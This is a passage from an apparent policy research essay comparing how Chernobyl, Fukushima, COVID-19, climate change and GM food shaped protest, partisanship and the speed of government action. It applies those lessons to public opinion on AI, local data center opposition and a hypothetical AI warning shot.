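| Switzerland | a few mass demonstrations | 84% | 24,000 |
| Netherlands | no change | 11% | 15,000 |
| France | slightly more protests, no clear rise in turnout | 103% | 9,000 |

The third column compares nuclear power's share of electricity in 1988 with the share that each government had planned in 1974.

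Koopmans and Duyvendak explain the differences mainly by political opportunities, conditions that make protest seem likely to succeed. In West Germany, a campaign against a planned reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria had drawn 80,000 people to a demonstration less than a month before Chernobyl. The movement had organizers, public attention and a building site to march on. The main opposition party already opposed the plant, while the federal and Bavarian governments insisted on finishing it, so protest looked necessary and potentially useful.

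The French anti-nuclear movement had shrunk since 1981, when the Socialists took power and kept building reactors despite their earlier promises. All the major French parties still supported nuclear power after Chernobyl. Germans demonstrated in Saarbrücken against the French plant at Cattenom, just across the border, but the French did not protest against it.

A government can slow a mobilization within weeks by delaying the decision people are protesting, without giving up its plans. The Dutch government was facing an election and was about to choose sites for two new nuclear plants. It quickly postponed the decision and ordered new studies, and the few Dutch rallies drew only a few dozen people. In October 1986, the Swiss government postponed its most controversial plant, at Kaiseraugst, which prevented a further revival of protest there.

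Movements also have to persuade people to see an event as a problem that somebody should solve, which sociologists call "framing". Koopmans and Duyvendak accept that framing matters but doubt that better arguments explain why some movements were more successful than others. Anti-nuclear groups across Europe used much the same slogans and symbols. The French first argued that nuclear power would lead to a police state, but the argument persuaded few people in France and became a major one in West Germany. Koopmans and Duyvendak think people accept a movement's framing more readily when the movement has some chance of winning.

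Koopmans and Duyvendak also argue that public attitudes followed policy. In 1978, French opponents of nuclear power slightly outnumbered supporters. By 1987 supporters were ahead, and Koopmans and Duyvendak think many opponents had come to accept what they couldn't change. In Denmark, which built no nuclear plants, opponents went from three points behind to 49 points ahead. The argument is less convincing for Italy, where opponents went from 24 points behind to 46 ahead. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in November 1987, so opinion there may well have changed before policy did.

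The comparison is also weaker evidence against grievance-based explanations than Koopmans and Duyvendak suggest. They say the four countries were in a similar position just after the accident because nobody yet knew where the fallout would land. But over the first year, West Germany and Switzerland, the two countries where turnout rose, received higher average radiation doses than France and the Netherlands. Fallout can't be the whole explanation, because there were also mass demonstrations at Brokdorf, in a lightly affected part of northern Germany. With only four countries, though, the effects of fallout and politics are hard to separate.

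The German sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp gives grievances a larger role, arguing that discontent leads people to protest if they also believe that taking part can make a difference. His book *Warum protestieren die Leute?* (2018) discusses the theory of collective action alongside theories based on organizational resources, political opportunities, framing and identity. *Rational choice and the dynamics of collective political action* (Finkel and Muller, 1998), a West German panel study, supports Opp's account. It found that people were more likely to protest if they wanted what the protest aimed to achieve and thought participation was important. Money and social pressure had little influence.

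An invented example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a person's motive to protest is their concern multiplied by the chance they think protest has of succeeding, and they join if the result is above 1. An accident doubles concern from 2 to 4 in two countries. In the first, people put the chance of success at 0.3, so their motive rises from 0.6 to 1.2 and they join. In the second, they put it at 0.05, so their motive rises only from 0.1 to 0.2 and they don't join. People in the first country wouldn't have protested without the accident, but the same accident isn't enough to make people in the second protest. This would explain how opposition to nuclear power could rise in France with hardly any effect on protest.

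An established movement can also make an accident less of a turning point. In Clean Energy Wire's *Nuclear power wouldn't have stood chance even without Chernobyl*, an interviewee argues that Chernobyl did less to start a debate in Germany than elsewhere because the German debate was already well under way. Germans could get information from the movement as well as from the government, and some went out with their own Geiger counters. This is compatible with a surge in protest, since people who have already made up their minds can mobilize quickly.

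### What people say would make them act on AI

AI has no equivalent of Wackersdorf on a national scale, so campaigners have tried to find out which concerns might lead people to protest. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk (the danger that AI causes human extinction).

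Each person answered 15 questions. In each one, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one that would make them most likely, and the one that would make them least likely, to take action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw a typical message about three times, alongside different alternatives. A message scores around zero if people pick it as the strongest about as often as the weakest. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call every message persuasive.

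Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about existential risk scored lowest. The three messages about children scored almost as high as those about jobs and were the most consistent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made a user doubt reality, lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero.

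Extinction came fourth of six themes among 18- to 24-year-olds and last or second to last in most other demographic groups. This differs from the paper's abstract, which puts it last in every group.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the score is low because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. These reasons are plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test them. If the second reason is right, a fast takeoff would be especially hard to campaign about, because the public would have to respond to growth it hadn't yet seen.

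The test is better evidence about which message to choose than about whether any message would work, because it measured preferences between messages rather than petitions signed or calls made. Even the winning message might move hardly anyone. The message about jobs may be weaker in practice than its score implies. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs and were worried, but they rarely connected their jobs with political action because they thought it was up to them to retrain and had nobody in particular to make demands of.

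Google search data also suggest that one family's story drew more interest in AI regulation than several years of expert warnings. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when leading researchers published their one-sentence warning, but stayed very low compared with later searches about AI and suicide. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when news outlets reported that the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide were suing OpenAI. However, searching for a topic doesn't indicate that someone will act on it.

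Some organizers have learned to explain abstract risks in terms of people's daily lives. *Lessons from the Khanom nuclear power plant conflict* (2026) describes how opponents of a planned nuclear plant in southern Thailand widened their movement to include fishing families, farmers and women's groups. University graduates used technical reports to explain what the plant might do to fish, water and children. One of them said that if campaigners had used only technical terms, people would have felt the issue had nothing to do with them.

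### Why data centers bring people out

The largest AI-related mobilization so far has been by residents across the United States who oppose data centers planned near their homes. Marches about AI safety have been small by comparison. Gallup found that about seven in ten Americans oppose having an AI data center built in their area.

Data Center Watch, a tracking project, counted $64 billion of American data center projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed by March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. These totals overstate what residents achieved, since many of the projects were only delayed and some might have run into trouble anyway. But they suggest that opposition was growing quickly well before most voters gave AI any political priority.

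In one case, local opposition mobilized within weeks. On June 17, 2025, the board of the county that includes Tucson, Arizona, approved a land deal for a very large data center called Project Blue. Residents filled public meetings to object to the water and electricity it would use. On August 6, seven weeks after the deal was approved, the city council voted unanimously against annexing the site. The company then continued the project outside the city with a different cooling system.

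Such a dispute has several of the conditions that helped anti-nuclear movements. Residents know where the building will stand, and a council has to vote on it by a certain date. They can expect to notice the effects in their bills or from their windows, so campaigners don't need to explain how a model works. Neighbors can see each other's yard signs and attend the same meeting, which makes it easier to draw in people who will join only once five or ten others have. A few hundred people can frighten a town council, though a national government might not notice them. These conditions also make success seem more likely, which is half of the motive in Opp's account.

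People can oppose a data center without agreeing about AI. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day and someone who fears that AI will cause human extinction can both object to a higher electricity bill. This broadens the coalition but limits what it will ask for. Many residents would be satisfied if the company paid for its own power or built somewhere else, but neither change would make the models trained in the data center safer.

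Data center campaigns also grew without a sudden AI incident. Their speed depends on having a local site and a scheduled decision, and an incident inside a developer's computers would provide neither. People alarmed by such an incident might still protest at the nearest data center, as Germans alarmed by the Chernobyl accident marched on the Brokdorf nuclear plant. They could join existing campaign groups, but a council that can refuse a new building usually has no power over a model already running elsewhere.

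## How quickly a new technology issue becomes partisan

Opposition to local data centers has so far come from both Republicans and Democrats. Issues can lose that kind of cross-party support, some much faster than others. In the United States, a partisan gap over COVID-19 opened within weeks, the gap over climate change took decades to develop, and genetically modified food never produced much of one. The speed seems to depend mainly on when party leaders start to disagree in public, which can be long after a danger appears.

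### How party leaders divide the public

Most people don't have time to study most political issues, so they often rely on party cues, which are signals from politicians about where a party stands. Leaders of rival parties take opposing positions, the news reports them, and supporters who know little about the subject adopt their own side's view.

In the Breakthrough Institute's *Unbalanced*, the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argue that people also move away from positions they hear from politicians they dislike. The share of American news stories that mention politicians rose from about a third in the late 1970s to about two-thirds by 2016, so people now see many more cues from both parties. A new issue could therefore divide the parties faster today than climate change did in the 1990s.

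A cue only affects people who hear it. Tesler (2017) found in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change, but did not influence their views of evolution. Evolution may be different because many people already have a religious reason for their view. The first people to change their opinions about a new technology are therefore probably those who follow politics closely but know little about the technology.

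Rival supporters can differ in their attitudes, for instance about whether the government should regulate AI, in how high they rank the issue (its salience), and in how much they trust a particular firm. With AI, the salience gap is bound to be tiny for now. If 1% of all voters call AI the country's biggest issue and the parties are about equal in size, the gap between them can't be much more than two points. The gaps in attitudes and trust aren't limited in this way and have plenty of room to grow.

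### COVID-19 divided Americans in about a month

Politicians diverged over COVID-19 before the public did. Green, Edgerton and colleagues (2020), in *Elusive consensus*, studied tweets by members of Congress and measured polarization by how accurately they could identify a member's party from a tweet's text and date alone. Democrats tweeted about the crisis more often and stressed the threats to public health and workers, while Republicans emphasized China and businesses more. The difference peaked in mid-February 2020, when hardly any Americans in either party named the virus as the country's top problem.

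Behavior diverged a few weeks later. Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020), in *Polarization and public health*, used location data from about 45 million mobile devices to count visits to shops, restaurants and other public places. In simplified form, their model for each county and week is

log(visits) = α × R + county + week + controls

- R is Donald Trump's share of the county's vote in 2016.
- α is the link between that share and visits, which the researchers estimated separately for each week, relative to late January.
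- county and week take out lasting differences between counties and changes that affected the whole country.
- controls include local cases and deaths, stay-at-home orders, population density, income and weather.

There was no significant partisan gap in visits in February. One appeared in March and grew until the week of May 11, when the coefficient on Trump's vote share (α) was 0.386. This implies roughly 15% more visits in a strongly Republican county, where Trump won 81% of the vote, than in a Democratic one, where he won 41%, after accounting for other factors.

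This gap was small compared with how much both sides reduced their visits. In the week of April 6 it was 11.5%, while visits nationwide had fallen by 64% since late January.

Surveys from the same weeks found larger differences. Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky (2021), in *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes*, surveyed 3,000 adults on March 20–23, about a week after Trump declared a national emergency. Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to be avoiding contact with others, 12 points more likely to be quarantining and nine points more likely to be washing their hands more often. The researchers adjusted for age, income, education, state and other characteristics. Almost all the party differences were larger than those between richer and poorer people or between college and high school graduates. But the parties didn't differ on restricting domestic travel.

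Some people may have exaggerated to match their party, as Gadarian and colleagues acknowledge. The gap was much smaller in a survey by Allcott and colleagues in early April, in which strong Democrats reported cutting their contact with others by 72% and strong Republicans by 68%. However, Allcott and colleagues also asked people to predict the number of new cases and offered a random half money for accuracy. The money didn't reduce the partisan gap in predictions, so people on both sides probably believed what they said.

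The peak in Congress came about five weeks before the March survey, which fits the cue explanation. The timing doesn't prove it, because the virus reached Democratic cities first and no set of controls can fully remove that difference. Better evidence comes from three studies that Allcott and colleagues cite, which found that people who happened to be more exposed to news playing down the virus did less social distancing.

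Canada is also a useful comparison because it faced the same virus, though its parties were already less hostile to each other. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* (Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues, 2020) describes agreement on the pandemic among both party leaders and the public there.

Nor is one party naturally more afraid of disease. When Barack Obama was president, Republicans were more concerned about Ebola than Democrats were.

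Partisan gaps can last. In *A tale of two pandemics*, Fan, Orhun and Turjeman (2023) used phone data and 13,334 survey responses to track the partisan gap over COVID-19 from April 2020 to February 2021. It didn't close, even among people at heightened risk of dying from the virus.

### Climate change took decades

Before the negotiations over the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, Republicans and Democrats had similar beliefs about climate change. By 2000, Gallup found a 14-point gap between the parties in the share who worried about it a great deal. By 2017 the gap was 49 points, an average increase of about two points a year.

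In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) examined what came before these changes in opinion. They combined nearly 200 polls into a measure of climate skepticism and counted political messages in news coverage by computer. Skepticism among Republicans tended to rise after Democratic politicians had appeared more often in climate news. They then ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans, in which Republicans expressed more skepticism after seeing Democratic politicians endorse climate science.

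Republican leaders, by contrast, sent few clear signals on climate change for a long time. While George W. Bush was president, fewer than 20% of their climate messages in the news cast doubt on the science. Democrats were much more visible. In 2007, the year after he released a climate documentary, former vice president Al Gore featured in more than half of Fox News stories on climate change.

Merkley and Stecula dispute the more familiar explanation, that fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks misled the public about climate change. They found that people who denied climate change appeared in no more than a quarter of news articles on the subject. But they accept that the campaign may have influenced Republican politicians, and by Obama's second term over 40% of Republican messages opposed climate science or climate policy. Industry could therefore have affected voters indirectly,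 by changing what their leaders said. Either way, the division grew as cues from party leaders accumulated, which took years with climate change but days with COVID-19, when the president was constantly commenting on the danger.

### Why genetically modified food stayed unpartisan

Genetically modified (GM) food did not set off a partisan fight in the United States, even though it involved unfamiliar science, large companies and a possible threat to health, and had bitterly divided people in France and several other European countries. According to *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus* (Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues, 2017), most Americans didn't realize that about three-quarters of the food on their supermarket shelves contained GM ingredients, and they preferred to leave decisions about it to experts.

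GM food probably stayed nonpartisan because neither party's leaders made it their cause. Disagreement among experts can't explain why climate change became partisan and GM food didn't, because American news contained more of it on GM food. Merkley and Stecula report that a contrarian expert disputed the first expert's view in roughly 40% of GM food articles that featured an expert, compared with 17% for climate change.

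Whether a technology becomes partisan can be arbitrary. HPV and hepatitis B can both cause cancer, but Kahan and colleagues note that many Americans fought mandatory vaccination of schoolgirls against HPV, which is sexually transmitted, while they accepted mandatory vaccination against hepatitis B.

### An experiment with the Zika virus

Kahan and colleagues tested whether the way people hear about a new danger is enough to divide them. They chose the Zika virus, which was in the news in 2016 but hadn't yet become a political issue. They used questions about values to sort a general sample of Americans by cultural outlook, then gave them different accounts of the virus to read. One was an ordinary public health story, one linked Zika to global warming, and one linked it to illegal immigration. The last two contained what the researchers call "culturally antagonistic memes", inflammatory arguments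 that one group uses to stigmatize another.

Both charged versions of the story divided people, but in opposite directions. The cultural groups that were more alarmed than others by the global warming version were less alarmed than others by the immigration version. *Framing by political advocacy groups may jeopardize public understanding of Zika*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that the immigration story left these groups less worried than the public health story did. The virus was the same in each version, so the framing must have caused the difference.

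Kahan and colleagues think this way of reasoning makes sense for each individual but is disastrous for everyone together. One person's opinion about climate change won't affect the climate, but that person can lose friends by holding the wrong one. The same is true of most people's opinions about AI. A partisan gap opened over COVID-19 even though people had a strong personal reason to get the facts right.

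The experiment measured cultural outlook rather than party, and it recorded reactions to something people had just read. It is good evidence that a new issue can become divisive very quickly, but it doesn't show how long the division would last or whether it would survive once people heard other accounts of the same virus.

### AI in 2026

American politicians began dealing with AI without fixed party positions. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied how three states passed AI laws. It found broad support in both parties, partly because legislators had no party line to follow and listened to academics whom both sides trusted. Agreement became harder as lobbyists organized, as proposals moved from study groups to strict rules, and as AI became part of older partisan disputes. Only about 2%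 of the legislators contacted took part in the survey, so the case studies are probably more reliable.

Neither party has a clear advantage with the public on AI still. The Washington Times reports that in a March 2026 NBC News poll, 20% of registered voters thought Republicans were better on the issue and 19% thought Democrats were. Another 33% thought neither party was adequate, and 24% saw little difference between them.

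Partisan gaps on AI are small when the question is about danger and larger when it is about what to do. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 Americans how risky AI would be for society and found almost no difference between the parties. But in an AP-NORC poll described in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to say that AI was developing too fast. The figures below are percentages of each party's supporters:

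| Answer | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is very or extremely risky for society | October 2025 | 49 | 47 | 2 | Eom and colleagues |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | June–July 2026 | 41 | 36 | 5 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | June–July 2026 | 69 | 54 | 15 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | June–July 2026 | 80 | 58 | 22 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
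| AI is developing too fast | Autumn 2026 | about 75 | about 50 | about 25 | Fortune |

Most other surveys show similar results. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that concern is nearly equal across the parties, but that they differ widely in whether they trust the United States to regulate AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found the same pattern among local policymakers in 2022 and 2023. Worry about one's own job is an exception. In early 2026, 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center they were worried about losing their job or working hours to AI.

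On most of these questions, at least half of each party is on the same side. The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports an AI Policy Institute poll in which 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release.

The partisan gaps also did not widen during the first half of 2026. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by three points among Democrats and five among Republicans, but these increases could be due to chance.

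Trust in particular firms has become partisan faster. Axios reports that in the Harris Poll's annual ranking of company reputations, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Axios connects this with the change of president, which is plausible, but two readings two years apart can't show when the gaps widened.

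The partisan gap for Anthropic was only one point, although the company had infuriated the Trump administration by refusing to remove safeguards against using its AI for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Apparently, a public dispute with a party's leader doesn't always turn that party's supporters against a company, at least not within months. Perhaps few Republicans had heard about the dispute.

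### The effect of Trump's opposition to a slowdown

By autumn 2026, the heads of some AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and President Trump opposed one because he feared China would gain an advantage. Even so, about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. Among all adults, 67%, probably including some Republicans, disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

His position may still have made Republicans less worried than they would otherwise have been. The poll can't show whether it did, because Republicans also attached more importance to economic growth and competition with China, and they could have reached the same view without him. A survey experiment could test his influence by telling a random half of Republicans about his position before asking all of them whether AI is moving too fast.

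Republican voters have also heard conflicting messages from their own side. In 2025, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large bill. Seventeen Republican governors opposed it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Cobb County Courier, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports that Republican leaders twice failed to get a measure blocking state AI laws through Congress, and that Trump then signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. In three polls during 2025, the Institute for Family Studies (2026) found that voters of both parties overwhelmingly opposed blocking state laws.

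Data centers then became a prominent issue in major races before the November midterm elections. That made AI more political without clearly making it partisan, since a Republican candidate in a town that opposes a data center has good reason to oppose it too.

### Whether partisanship speeds action or blocks it

A party that adopts a cause gives it politicians who will campaign on it and bring it to a vote. After Chernobyl, anti-nuclear protest surged in West Germany, where the main opposition party supported the movement, but grew little in France, where no major party did. In the United States, neither major party has adopted AI as a cause yet, and with so many voters dissatisfied with both, either could gain by adopting it first.

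Becoming partisan hurts a cause when it needs votes from the other party. Suppose the US Senate has 50 members from each party, and a bill on AI safety tests needs 60 votes, as most bills there do in practice. With 35 supporters in each party, the bill passes easily with 70 votes. If Democrats then make it their main cause and Republicans turn against it, support might shift to 50 Democrats and five Republicans. The bill would then fail with 55 votes, even though Democrats are much more committed to it than before.

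Something like this happened with climate change. Merkley and Stecula point out that because fewer seats in Congress were competitive, Republican politicians could vote against climate measures that most Americans wanted with little risk of losing office. Partisanship therefore helps an issue most when nobody in power is paying attention to it, or when the party that adopts it can act alone. The 99–1 vote suggests that Congress can move quickly on AI while the parties still agree, though removing a clause from a bill is much easier than passing a new law.

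In the first weeks after an AI warning shot, President Trump could act faster than Congress, so his reaction would matter more than the average voter's. If he said the incident didn't justify a slowdown, many Republicans would hear this before forming their own opinion, and the COVID-19 evidence suggests that a clear partisan gap could open within about a month. If he changed his mind and ordered a pause, many Republicans would probably follow him, but some Democrats might distrust the pause because he ordered it.

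People who want support from both parties would therefore have little time to win it. Kahan and colleagues advised health agencies to publish clear information quickly, while most people's views of Zika were still unformed. For AI, this would mean that experts trusted by both parties are ready to explain an incident in its first days, before politicians connect it to an older dispute.

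## How public pressure reaches governments, and how long it takes

Governments sometimes act within days of a shock and sometimes never act. Public alarm explains only part of the difference. Much also depends on what officials have ready when the shock comes, such as a finished proposal or a legal power they can use the same day.

### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon described this process in 1984, after interviewing people who worked on health and transportation policy in Washington. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, explains that Kingdon divided policymaking into three "streams" that mostly run independently of each other:

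- Problems: conditions that people think the government should do something about.
- Policies: proposals that experts, officials and lobbyists have been developing, often for years.
- Politics: the national mood, elections and changes of government.

A "policy window" opens when someone can attach an available proposal to a pressing problem while the politics are favorable, and it usually closes soon after. Kingdon called the people who watch for these moments "policy entrepreneurs". Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) notes that they can be visible, like lobbyists, or hidden, like academics.

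A law can pass sooner after an event if the proposal is already written. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which widened police and surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Birkland points out that the political right had wanted many of its provisions for years. The official commission on the attacks started work more than a year after they happened and didn't report on what went wrong until 2004, long after Congress had changed the law. A very fast law may therefore address what its supporters already wanted to fix rather than the cause of the event.

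Thomas Birkland, who studies which disasters change the policy agenda, defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare, harmful, concentrated on a particular community, and known to officials and the public at the same time. An AI incident that a company discloses late wouldn't meet the last condition, and the delay would give the company time to prepare its own account.

Birkland's best-known comparison is between the Three Mile Island accident and the Exxon Valdez tanker spill, which released about 10 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989. According to the publisher's description of his *After Disaster* (1997), public outrage over the spill ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The resulting law passed in August 1990, 17 months after the spill. Three Mile Island had less concrete results. It did no visible damage, and the nuclear industry argued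 to Congress that the safety systems had worked, whereas oil companies avoided talking about the Exxon Valdez. American nuclear policy had also changed a great deal in the five years before the accident.

Birkland found that events matter most where organized groups exist to use them. After the oil spill, environmental groups testified in Congress more often and named specific spills when they did. Hurricanes do far more damage than oil spills, but few groups campaign for a new hurricane policy, so hurricanes tend to lead to relief money and little else. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting (1998)*, which compares natural disasters with industrial accidents, reports that groups often try to expand or contain an issue after an event. Groups that want to contain it benefit from delay, because by the third stage of Downs's cycle people have started to think about the cost.

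Birkland's theory of focusing events explains past cases better than it predicts new ones. He looks for effects over the two years after an event and says nobody can know how much the event will focus attention until they have seen those effects. He also warns that an event does not guarantee change.

### The public as a thermostat

When a government does act, demand for further action tends to fall. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed a simple model of this, which he later developed with Stuart Soroka:

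R = P* − P

- P* is the amount of policy the public wants, for example how strictly it wants the government to regulate AI.
- P is the amount of policy it actually has.
- R is how much more policy it asks for. If R is negative, people want less.

Suppose the public's preferred strictness for AI rules (P*) is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the actual rules are at 40. The gap between them (R) is 20. An incident then raises P* to 70, so R rises to 30. If the legislature tightens the rules to 65, R drops to 5. A pollster who asks whether people want "more" regulation is measuring R and could easily conclude that the incident's effect has worn off, even though people still want stricter rules than before the incident.

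The model describes change over years rather than weeks, mainly because the data behind it are yearly. Wlezien compared yearly federal budgets with yearly surveys of whether Americans thought the government spent too much or too little on things like defense and health. He found that people wanted less additional spending after budgets had risen. *Degrees of Democracy*, by Soroka and Wlezien, reports similar responses across 19 policy areas in the United States, Britain and Canada, also based on budget data. Data like these can't show what happens in the first month after an accident.

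People may well react faster than that. Wlezien mentions that most of the response to defense budgets found in each March's surveys was already visible in polls from the previous December. Germans' environmental concern fell in the weeks after the nuclear phase-out was announced in May 2011, as the thermostatic model would predict. This single case is limited evidence, but it suggests that a government can reduce pressure just by announcing a decision.

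The thermostat model may not apply to AI yet. Coggins, Stimson and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the Thermostat*, argue that most people know little about budgets and guess what the government is doing based on which party holds the White House. This guesswork is possible only on issues where the parties regularly oppose each other. Opinion on those issues moves in cycles that follow changes of party control, perhaps every 8 to 12 years. On other issues, a social movement or a powerful series of events can change what people want in absolute terms, and a new president doesn't reverse the change. AI currently looks more like the second kind of issue in the United States.

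### Germany's 111 days

Germany's decision to leave nuclear power after Fukushima is a good case for timing because each step has a date:

- **March 11, 2011 (day 0).** An earthquake and tsunami cut off cooling at the Fukushima plant.
- **March 14 (day 3).** Chancellor Angela Merkel suspends the extension of reactor lifetimes that her own government passed in 2010. By the next day, the government has also decided to take the seven oldest reactors offline for three months. An eighth is already out of operation.
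- **March 26 (day 15).** Large anti-nuclear marches take place in four cities.
- **March 27 (day 16).** Merkel's party, the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), loses power in the state of Baden-Württemberg after 58 years. The Green Party goes on to lead a state government for the first time.
- **May 30 (day 80).** The governing coalition agrees to close every reactor by 2022. Merkel accepts the findings of an expert commission that she appointed in March, as Bellona (2011), an environmental organization, reported that day.
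- **June 6 (day 87).** The cabinet adopts the bill, according to *German cabinet passes nuclear exit bill* (2011).
- **June 30 (day 111).** The Bundestag, the federal parliament, passes it by 513 votes to 79, with eight abstentions (Bundestag's *Endgültiges Ergebnis der Namentlichen Abstimmung Nr. 1* (2011)).
- **August 6 (day 148).** The law comes into force.

Merkel suspended the extension of nuclear plant lifetimes 12 days before the big marches and 13 days before the Baden-Württemberg election, so she was acting on pressure she expected, before it had fully arrived. Skea, Lechtenböhmer and Asuka (2013), in *Climate policies after Fukushima*, say CDU leaders feared losing votes in the coming elections and eventually losing any chance of a coalition with the Greens. They had reason to worry, because nearly half of voters in Baden-Württemberg called energy the most important election issue,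 according to Clean Energy Wire's *Looking back*.

Merkel may also have sincerely changed her mind. In 2006 she had called it "absurd" to shut down safe nuclear plants, and DW's *Fukushima triggered Germany's nuclear phaseout* (2021) attributes her reversal to seeing a meltdown in a country with Japan's reputation for technology and safety. Nobody can cleanly separate the two motives. Still, the timing shows that an approaching election can shorten the lag, because politicians can respond before the vote.

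### The majority and the law that Germany already had

Germany had done most of the persuading and policy writing before the accident, so the 111 days understate how long both take. In April 2009, two years before Fukushima, the polling institute FORSA found that 66% of Germans wanted to keep the existing phase-out or speed it up, 12% wanted to slow it down, and 18% opposed closing the plants at all. These figures, from the Federal Environment Ministry's *FORSA survey* (2009), call for some caution because the minister who published them was using them to attack the nuclear industry. But other polls gave similar results. In one from January 2007, cited in the University of Texas at Austin's *Nuclear Power in Germany* (2014), 47% favored a faster phase-out, 31% a slower one and 17% none.

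The phase-out in these questions was a law that took effect in 2002, after a government of Social Democrats and Greens had agreed it with the electricity companies in 2000. According to Clean Energy Wire's *The history behind Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2021), it limited reactors to 32 years of operation, so in theory the last one would have closed in 2022. Merkel's coalition then added eight years for seven reactors and 14 years for the other ten.

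In 2011, parliament mostly restored the 2002 phase-out law. *After Fukushima*, by BASE, the federal office responsible for nuclear waste safety, explains that the new act cancelled the extension and restored each plant's original electricity allotment. The main additions were the immediate closure of eight reactors and fixed closing dates for the rest. World Nuclear News' *Last decade of German nuclear power* notes that earlier governments had already planned the 2022 end date. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream had been ready for about a decade. The campaign for a phase-out took 36 years, counting from the first large occupation of a German reactor site, at Wyhl in 1975.

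The accident still made a large difference. A ministry poll found 63% of Germans against the lifetime extension and 25% in favor, and some 40,000 people protested against it in Berlin, but the government passed it anyway in 2010. Majority opposition and a ready policy changed the government's course five months after the extension became law only because a reactor in a rich democracy had melted down in the meantime.

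Acting this quickly had legal and financial consequences. In 2013 a court in the state of Hesse ruled that the temporary shutdown of the Biblis plant had been unlawful, partly because officials hadn't given the operator a proper hearing first. Energy companies also sued over the phase-out, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, twelve years after the accident and a few months later than planned because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

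### Why Britain kept building plans

Britain kept its plans for new reactors. Its government quickly asked the chief nuclear inspector, Mike Weightman, to review the safety of British plants. He found no reason to curtail their operation and recommended fairly small improvements. A government can influence the outcome of an inquiry by choosing the question. Skea and colleagues describe Weightman's assignment as a narrow technical one, unlike that of the German commission, which considered whether the country should use nuclear power at all.

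The politics were different too. In a poll from the summer of 2011, 36% of Britons supported building new nuclear plants and 28% opposed it. The Liberal Democrats had opposed nuclear power at the previous election, but as junior partners in the government they had accepted its nuclear plans. Environmental groups also opposed nuclear power but put more effort into campaigning against coal and oil. Britain therefore had no popular alternative to the government's plans, and nobody powerful was pushing for one.

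The German decision eventually affected Britain through two German utilities. In March 2012 RWE and E.ON, which were closing reactors at home, pulled out of a joint venture to build new ones in Britain.

Japan took 18 months to reach a weaker decision than Germany's. In June 2012 its government offered the public three options, including ending nuclear power, and got a clear answer from polls and a weekend of structured discussion. In September it announced that it aimed to use no nuclear power by the end of the 2030s, but the full cabinet never approved the strategy, and a new government dropped the goal after the December election.

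### How long other decisions took

The table below starts each lag on the day the shock became widely known and ends it on the day of the decision.

| Shock | Decision | Type | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Boeing 737 MAX crash, March 10, 2019 | United States grounds the plane, March 13, 2019 | executive order to airlines | 3 days |
| Fukushima, March 11, 2011 | Germany suspends lifetime extension, March 14, 2011 | executive decision | 3 days |
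| US news of thalidomide, July 15, 1962 | Drug law signed, October 10, 1962 | legislation | 87 days |
| Cambridge Analytica, March 17, 2018 | California privacy law signed, June 28, 2018 | legislation | 103 days |
| Fukushima, March 11, 2011 | Bundestag passes phase-out, June 30, 2011 | legislation | 111 days |
| Sputnik, October 4, 1957 | Law creating NASA signed, July 29, 1958 | legislation | 298 days |
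| ChatGPT, November 30, 2022 | Presidential order on AI, October 30, 2023 | executive order | 334 days |

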